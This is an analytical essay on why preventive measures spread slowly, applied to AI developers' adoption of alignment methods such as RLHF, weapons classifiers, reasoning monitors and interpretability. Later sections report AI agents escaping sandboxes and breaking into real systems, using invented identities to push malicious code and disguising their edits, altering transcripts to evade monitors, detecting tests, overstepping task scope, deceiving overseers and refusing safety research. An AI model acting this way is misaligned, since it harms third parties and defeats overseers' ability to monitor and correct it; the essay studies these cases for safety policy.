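Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood wall, and voters who never hear about it cannot show that the belief is wrong. Short thinks state and local officials should feel emboldened to invest more in prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

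### Why rational voters might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows mathematically that prevention can go unrewarded even if voters are fully rational. In the paper's model, politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them at very high rates.

A much simpler example shows how suspicion could have this effect. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mayors profit from building contracts and always build a flood wall. The other 80 are honest and build one only if their town needs it, which is true of one town in ten. On average, eight honest mayors build walls, so 20 of the 28 mayors who build are dishonest. A voter who cannot judge whether a wall is necessary should therefore conclude that a mayor who builds one has a 71% chance of being dishonest. Honest mayors who want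 to keep their jobs will then avoid building even necessary walls. Flood relief arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the damage.

The remedy would also differ. Publicity could win votes for a mayor whose voters had not heard of the wall, but it would hurt one whose voters suspected corruption. The second mayor would need an independent engineer to confirm that the town was at risk.

The model shows only that this outcome is possible. The surveys give it little support, because respondents did not find the risk of waste or corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief.

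### How firms come to depend on emergencies

Inside a firm, senior managers decide who gets the credit. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how firms can end up rewarding people who fix crises and neglecting the work that would have prevented them. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. In a factory, the process works like this:

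1. Output falls short of its target, and managers press people to work harder.
2. Workers take fewer breaks and work overtime. When that is not enough, they skip maintenance and training.
3. Output rises at once, because a machine that misses a service usually keeps running for a while.
4. The machines deteriorate, breakdowns become more common and output falls below the target again.
5. Managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

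Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. To see why it is tempting, suppose a team spends 32 hours a week on production and eight on maintenance. If it spends all 40 hours on production instead, its output immediately rises by 25%. If its productivity then falls by 2% a month, output stays above the original level for about eleven months. A manager who is promoted within that time leaves with an excellent record, and the next manager has to deal with the breakdowns.

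Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from the early improvement. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, pressure from managers produces six more hours of work per person each week. Two of these come from less idle time and four from skipped training and improvement work. The managers see only the total, so they attribute all six hours to less idle time, three times the true figure, and apply pressure more readily next time.

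Promotions then strengthen the habit. A firm with frequent emergencies promotes the people who handle them best, and these people tend to favour others like themselves. A project leader at one firm said that rescuing troubled projects was the way to advance there. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company.

The chemical company Du Pont fell into the trap. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on urgent repairs. A team at the company turned its analysis into a simulation, played like a board game, in which staff ran a plant and saw that planned maintenance made results worse before it improved them. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Direct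 maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers had expected this and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The refinery's staff estimated the gain at $43 million a year, for a cost of $320,000 a year. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open.

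These cases make the capability trap plausible but do not show how common it is. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so those that joined may have had better managers. At Lima, the threat of closure also gave the remaining workers an unusually strong reason to improve. The evidence on promotions comes from interviews, not personnel records.

Performance-improving innovations can also fall into this trap if they take time away from production and their gains arrive late. Most of the programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied aimed to improve quality or speed up product development, and they failed for the same reasons. Fewer than 10% of America's 1,000 largest companies had a well-developed total quality management programme, although the method raises performance when firms use it seriously.

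### Lucky escapes and visible failures

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It can show an organisation a danger without the harm of an accident. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. A manager who takes a dangerous shortcut and avoids disaster by luck can therefore expect about as much credit as one whose project was never in danger.

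In further experiments, participants told about past near misses made riskier choices than those who were not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This is hard to defend as sensible learning, because people who had learned that the danger was smaller should also have lowered their estimate.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like a disaster the system had withstood. How an organisation describes a near miss may therefore matter as much as whether it reports one, and this could also apply to AI incidents.

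Actual failures are harder to mistake for successes. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. If so, an organisation that prevents failures also loses its best source of lessons.

But the statistical method behind this result may be unreliable. Madsen and Desai related the chance that a launch would fail to the organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this kind of method on random data in which no learning takes place, and the method nearly always finds strong evidence of learning. This happens because the total of failures stays constant during a run of successes, and the run always ends with a failure. Each failure therefore occurs when the total of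 successes is at its highest for that run, so past successes seem to make failure more likely and past failures seem to make it less likely.

The same paper applies a better method to about 112,000 American liver transplants and finds no direct evidence that hospitals learned from failure. If anything, a patient was slightly more likely to die within a day of surgery if the hospital's previous patient had. The rocket study differed in some details, and a hospital may learn less from one death than a launch company does from an exploded rocket. The transplant result therefore does not refute the rocket study, but the claim that organisations learn more from failure needs better evidence.

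### Organisations that do pay for prevention

Many firms spend heavily on prevention even though they face the same pressures as Du Pont. One reason is that small accidents happen often enough to show whether a precaution works. The Lima refinery had more than 640 pump failures in a year, so its managers could see an improvement quickly, and the refinery kept the savings. The managers who had paid for the maintenance could point to the results while still in their jobs.

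An insurer can similarly reward a firm for preventing harms that are too rare for the firm to learn from on its own. In the early nineteenth century Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, fitted his mill with better fire protection and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged all mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other owners founded their own insurance company, which inspected its members' mills and charged them less if they had few fires. The new company could compare many mills, and its lower premiums rewarded careful owners every year.

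Inspections can show whether precautions are in place without anyone having to wait for an accident. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied randomly selected inspections by California's safety regulator in dangerous industries. Injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected ones, and injury costs fell by 26%. They found no sign that the inspections led to job losses. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the company cases, though it concerns fairly common injuries.

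All of these arrangements work less well for rare catastrophes. An insurer has few past losses from which to set a premium, and an inspector can check that a precaution is in place but not that it would work. Success in preventing frequent accidents can even be misleading. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at another BP refinery, in Texas City. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that it was also managing the risk of fires and explosions at its American refineries. Injury rates were a poor measure of that risk, because the precautions that prevent slips and falls do little to prevent explosions.

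## Which alignment methods AI developers have adopted

AI developers face a problem similar to BP's at Texas City, because the failures they see every day are a poor guide to the worst ones. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting people is tested millions of times a day, but a method for keeping a very capable system under its developer's control may guard against an event that never happens. If preventive innovations spread more slowly, we would expect developers to have adopted methods with an everyday benefit quickly and those aimed only at preventing catastrophe slowly.

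Nobody keeps a register of which methods each company uses, so the evidence comes from research papers, company statements and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The table below covers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies with the strongest public models in late 2026. The counts are minimums. They include methods a company reported only for earlier models, on the assumption that it still uses them.

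Most of the methods change how a company trains a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Later stages, called fine-tuning, turn it into an assistant.

### The adoption record

| Method | First published | First known use with a released model | Companies reporting it, of 3 | Cost to the developer | Gain users notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
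| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 2017 | 2022, OpenAI | 3 | Under 2% of pretraining computation in 2022 | Large |
| Training on written principles | 2022 | 2023, Anthropic's Claude | 3 | Low, since AI judgments replace many human ones | Some: fewer evasive refusals |
| Classifiers that block weapons requests | 2025 | 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic | At least 2 | About 1% extra computation, down from 24% | None |
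| Filtering of training data | 2019 for obscenity, 2025 for weapons knowledge | 2019, Google's T5; 2024 for weapons knowledge, GPT-4o | 3, for some kind of harmful text | Under 1% of training computation in a 2025 test | None |
| Alignment data in pretraining | 2026 | None confirmed | Unclear | 2 to 4 points on capability tests | None |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 2025 | 2024, tests of OpenAI's o1 | At least 2 | Computation, staff time and limits on training | None |
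| Interpretability tools | 2010s, for image models | 2025, audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 2 | Years of research, though some finished tools are cheap | None |
| Iterated amplification | 2018 | None known | 0 | High, since people must break tasks into parts | Unknown |

All three companies use both of the methods that users notice, as the usual view predicts. But they have also adopted methods whose benefits users don't see. All three filter training data, and at least two run weapons classifiers, monitor written reasoning and use interpretability tools.

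The dates also don't fit the usual view that preventive innovations spread more slowly. Weapons classifiers went from publication to released models within months, while RLHF took about five years. This comparison is unfair, though, because researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots, years before anyone sold a chatbot it could improve, whereas the classifiers were nearly ready for use when Anthropic published them.

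The sample is also very small, with eight methods and three companies over less than a decade. The companies hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, so their decisions to adopt a method are not really independent.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying of the company's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Companies have little reason to write up a method they tried and dropped. They may also use a method before anyone publishes it. For example, OpenAI filtered weapons knowledge out of GPT-4o's training data about a year before the main public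 tests of such filtering appeared. A score of 3 in the table is therefore much more reliable than a score of 0.

### How RLHF became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came out of safety research. Programmers usually give a learning system its goal as a formula, and a system can score well on a badly chosen formula while doing something nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with human judgments. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour.

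OpenAI later applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model that predicted text well but followed instructions poorly. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the remedy in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It had three steps:

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by contractors.
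2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that would predict these rankings.
3. The language model wrote new answers, and training pushed it towards those with high scores.

In the second step, the scores r of two answers, A and B, have to satisfy

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

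as closely as possible. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The third step then looks for a model that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt and y the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have given it after the first step. The number β sets a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find peculiar answers that the reward model overrates.

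People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

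RLHF made a better product because GPT-3 already had much of the ability users wanted and only needed training to apply it to their requests. For everyday tasks, making a system do what people intend is both an alignment goal and what customers pay for. The improvement was also easy to observe and try, since anyone could ask GPT-3 and the RLHF-trained model the same question and see the difference in a minute, much as an Iowa farmer could compare two rows of corn.

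OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, Meta released Llama 2 that July, and Google released Gemini that December, all trained with RLHF. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that RLHF also reduces insults and other behaviour that companies would want to avoid even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe.

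Training on written principles spread for similar reasons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model also replaced contractors in judging which answers were less harmful. This spared people from reading a lot of unpleasant text, and the resulting assistant tended to explain its objections instead of evading the question. OpenAI later trained models to reason about its written rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches as common at leading developers.

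The part of RLHF that pleases users spread quickly, but it can work against safety. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. RLHF also depends on people recognising a good answer, so it should work less well on tasks too hard for them to judge. Many researchers expect the most dangerous failures to occur on those tasks.

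Some critics think RLHF increased the danger by making language models profitable, which attracted investment, much as the safety lamp let mine owners open more dangerous seams. Christiano replied in 2023 that holding the method back would have gained little, because developers would soon have found it or something similar. OpenAI's records give this some support. The instruction-following models it made standard for customers in January 2022 had learned mostly by imitating highly rated answers, and customers didn't get models trained with the full method until that November.

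### The safety tax

A safety tax is what a safety technique costs its user in money, effort, delay or lost capability. For a developer deciding whether to adopt an alignment method,

net gain = gain in ordinary use + developer's share of the averted harm − safety tax

RLHF is worth adopting for its performance gains alone. A method that only averts catastrophes brings no such gains, and it may spare the developer few losses because most of the victims would be outsiders. Developers will adopt such a method only if it requires little sacrifice or if they care about more than their own losses. Dung and Mai give an extreme example. If everyone agreed to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, the systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up so much performance.

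A method's alignment tax can vary with how it is applied and with the size of the model. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered the scores of small models on many tests but raised those of larger ones.

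Alignment pretraining is a newer attempt to keep the alignment tax low. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was extra documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The models then answered questions that described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The extra documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions about situations the extra documents did not cover, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

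Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, fine-tuned models that had been trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models that had not. The documents worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, so a company could apply the method to a model it already has.

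Tice and colleagues call the tax minimal because the average score on seven capability tests fell only from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Some individual scores fell further. When the documents were present throughout training, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. When they were added late, that score fell by only two points, but the score on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 47%. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real and also occur in large models, a company that leads its rivals by a point or two might well consider the losses too large.

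The benefit is also uncertain. Choosing between two written options is only a proxy for how a capable system would behave with real power, and the models tested were far weaker than those companies now sell.

### Classifiers and their falling cost

Classifiers that block requests for help with biological or chemical weapons are separate programs that check requests and answers. Almost their only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. Very few paying customers want to build such a weapon, so customers notice the classifier only when it blocks a harmless question or slows down an answer.

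Anthropic has published figures on how much computation successive versions of its constitutional classifiers need and how often they refuse harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues introduced the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In tests of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical.

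The next version cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a version that added only about 1% to computation and wrongly refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. Much of the reduction in computation came from running a very lightweight check on every conversation and a more intensive one only on those that looked suspicious.

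Anthropic began using classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the cheapest version was available, and OpenAI introduced its own safeguards against biological weapons requests that year. Both companies accepted a safety tax for a benefit that no customer would see. Anthropic had also publicly committed to having strong protections in place before it released a model that might give substantial help with such weapons, and breaking that commitment would have harmed the company.

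Companies can also test classifiers by paying people to attack them, an advantage over most precautions against rare disasters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the results of its reward programmes for outside testers between April and September 2026. Engineers can therefore see whether a new version is better without waiting for a real attack. They cannot learn from these tests whether anyone would have carried out an attack if the classifier had not existed.

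### A monitor that was not running

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of misconduct. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that such a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one given only the model's actions. This monitoring takes relatively little computation. The larger burden is that companies have to avoid training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, because it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

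In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, which had not been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

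OpenAI then acted quickly. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring of written reasoning. By November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release, monitoring covered most uses inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

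This is probably the clearest sign in the AI record that preventive methods are adopted more slowly. OpenAI had published evidence for the method sixteen months before the break-in, but it extended monitoring to most of its work only after a visible failure, much as Parliament required second mine shafts only after the Hartley disaster. The case also shows a weakness in the adoption table, which would have counted OpenAI as a user of this method in June 2026.

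There are some innocent explanations. OpenAI's November monitor may have been much better than anything available in July, and staff may reasonably have expected the sandboxes to hold. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence. According to Henry, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and it could not rule out having missed better attempts.

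### Cheap methods that fail together

Developers combine several methods in the hope that some will work when others fail. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail in the same circumstances. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

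Even a partial overlap in the causes of failure makes methods much more likely to fail together. If three methods each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, they will fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would hardly reduce that 5%.

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. These included a sudden jump in capability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a developer unwilling to accept the safety tax. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven. Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, were both vulnerable to the same five and one more. All three methods are cheap because they fit into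 the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, which is also why they share weaknesses.

The two most expensive methods did better. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, and a new model learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai's summary table lists one clear weakness for iterated amplification and none for Scientist AI, apart from their cost.

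If Dung and Mai are right, companies that choose methods for convenience will end up with many safeguards that tend to fail at the same time. Carmakers similarly strengthened only the side of the car that the institute tested. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for the expensive methods as long as those companies fear falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

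The argument is plausible, but it rests on two researchers' judgments, which they call exploratory. In their table, they list iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in their text they write that it may suffer from both. The expensive methods may also look sound mainly because nobody has used them on an advanced model and seen what goes wrong.

Cheap alignment methods do not all have the same weaknesses. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, is fairly cheap, and Dung and Mai find only two conditions under which it would fail. Their analysis leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training, so companies use a more varied mix than the three cheap methods alone.

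### Methods that do not yet work well

A company may also neglect a method because it is not good enough yet. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, for example, a year after the RLHF paper. The two methods had similar scientific origins, but nobody has made iterated amplification practical for a leading model. Its failure to spread is therefore not evidence that developers undervalue prevention.

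Interpretability provides a better test, because companies have invested in it for years. Its researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident never mentions interpretability. Nobody seems to have examined the main model's internal activity during the incident, and METR could not even question the model afterwards. Henry accepts that this was partly because the tools are young.

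The largest interpretability teams have shifted towards practical work. Google DeepMind's team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models and turned to practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 and now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of how a model works has proved hard to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in some of its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

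This supports the rival explanation fairly strongly. The people with the most reason to promote interpretability say it is not ready to be the main alignment method, so developers who rely on other methods are not necessarily neglecting a good precaution. Simpler tools can still outperform it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons, the small units inside a network, to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

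If immaturity is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to adopt interpretability tools soon after the tools start to work, and Anthropic has done so. Its ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Anthropic also used a tool that turns internal activity into text to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method only afterwards, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

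But Anthropic built these tools itself and is unusually committed to interpretability, so a less committed company might wait longer. Preventive methods may also take longer to develop. Seed producers developed hybrids last for the regions where they expected the least profit, and companies may likewise put less research into methods that customers will not notice. A method can then be immature partly because it is preventive, and adoption records cannot separate the effects of immaturity and prevention on how quickly it spreads.

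Interpretability may soon have more to offer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. One alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

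### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited a high level of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

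This case shows that developers don't always put performance ahead of prevention. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and its competitors were releasing new ones every few weeks. The case also suggests that alignment tests can influence a decision when they give a clear result before release, even if no disaster has occurred.

The evidence is weaker for methods aimed only at preventing catastrophe. Customers would soon notice an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier had made this kind of failure embarrassing as well as dangerous. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

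On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as a goal. The company would face a harder test if a model passed every check that customers care about, failed only one for a remote danger, and had no replacement due within a few weeks.

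## Whether the remedies that worked elsewhere would work on AI developers

In that harder test, a developer would have to give up sales to prevent a harm its customers might never have noticed. Carmakers and browser makers made similar sacrifices when a rating, a rule or a few engineers' decision about defaults led them to. Whether the same remedies would work on AI developers depends on how closely those developers resemble the adopters they worked on before.

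### How AI developers compare with other adopters

| Feature | An earlier case | AI developers | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deciders | A few browser makers | Three companies have the strongest public models | Faster |
| Time between versions | About five years for a car | Weeks or months | Faster |
| Knowledge of the precaution | Villagers in Los Molinas did not follow germ theory | Staff often invented the method | Faster |
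| Who suffers the harm | Car exhaust mostly harms other people | A catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders | Slower |
| What rivals gain from a delay | Nothing, when a household buys a bed net | Customers, staff and investors | Slower |
| Past losses to learn from | Many thousands of road deaths a year | None, for the worst events | Slower |

Having only a few developers to persuade is a temporary advantage. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Even if three companies are persuaded to adopt a safety method, within about a year anyone with enough computers can run a similarly capable model without it.

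Short release cycles let a company add a precaution quickly, but they also make delay more damaging to the company. A month's delay uses up less than 2% of the sales life of a car that sells for five years. If an AI model leads its rivals for only four months, the same delay uses up a quarter of its lead.

The lack of past disasters may matter less than it seems. Post-quantum encryption spread quickly although nobody had built a quantum computer that could break the older encryption. But engineers largely agreed on what such a computer could do, the protection was cheap, and companies that adopted it didn't lose customers to rivals. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and some of the methods for preventing one are expensive.

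The externality and the competition between developers are harder to dismiss, and they make each other worse. A developer that delays a release to protect outsiders may also lose sales to a competitor.

### Making the harm visible

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, accidentally and vividly demonstrated a hidden danger. In a cybersecurity exercise, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left the agents connected to the internet.

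UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

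AISI had itself been slow to adopt a precaution it already used in all its other evaluations, fine-grained controls on internet access. For this evaluation, it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It has since tightened internet access and begun to introduce monitoring of each test as it runs.

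Commercial pressure can hardly explain this delay, since AISI sells nothing and exists to study such dangers. A long run of uneventful tests may have made the old arrangement seem safe, much as Israeli drivers stopped removing their radio panels. If so, rules that ended competition between companies would still leave some of the delay. This is only one case, though, and AISI acted within an hour of seeing the problem.

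AI incidents can also stay hidden in a company's own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Unlike an averted flood, an AI near miss usually leaves a record, so companies can discover it if a rule requires them to read their records or they make a habit of it.

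Bengio and colleagues, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is the most direct expert support for the idea that slow adoption, and not only immature science, causes harm in AI. But they give no count of these incidents, and almost any accident looks preventable afterwards.

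Their summary also suggests that the gap is widest for familiar harms. They call the science on sexual images of children comparatively mature and name standardisation and adoption among the main constraints. Most of their priorities for loss of control are research problems, such as how to test a model that can tell it is being tested. Sexual images of children are a common and well-documented harm, so developers can't be failing to adopt the safeguards because the harm is invisible.

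### Whether the tests track catastrophic risk

Evaluations can speed up adoption in the right direction only if they are good proxy measures. The July incident may overstate the danger because customers don't get Mythos 5 with the filters off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agent may also have thought that the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

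Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that last excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. However, the replays really were simulations, so the model's conclusion was true despite its bad reasoning, and it is hard to know how it would reason if the targets were real.

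Reassuring results are no easier to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models frequently refused to do the research. The test involved a different task and different models from the July exercise, and nobody could have predicted the fake identities from its results.

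Improvement over time is also hard to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often included remarks that they were being tested. The models may have become safer, or better at detecting tests. Car regulators have faced the same problem. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

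Doctors trust blood pressure as a proxy because trials showed that lowering it prevents strokes. Nobody can run a comparable trial for an AI catastrophe. Researchers could still check whether models that do badly in tests cause more small incidents in ordinary use. That would be useful, but it would not settle how well the tests predict catastrophes.

### Cheap tools and defaults

Shared tools reduce the effort of adopting a precaution. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and it openly shares many of its other tools. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour. Such tools probably help small developers and outside researchers most. A large company can write its own, and its bigger expense is retraining or delaying a model after a bad result.

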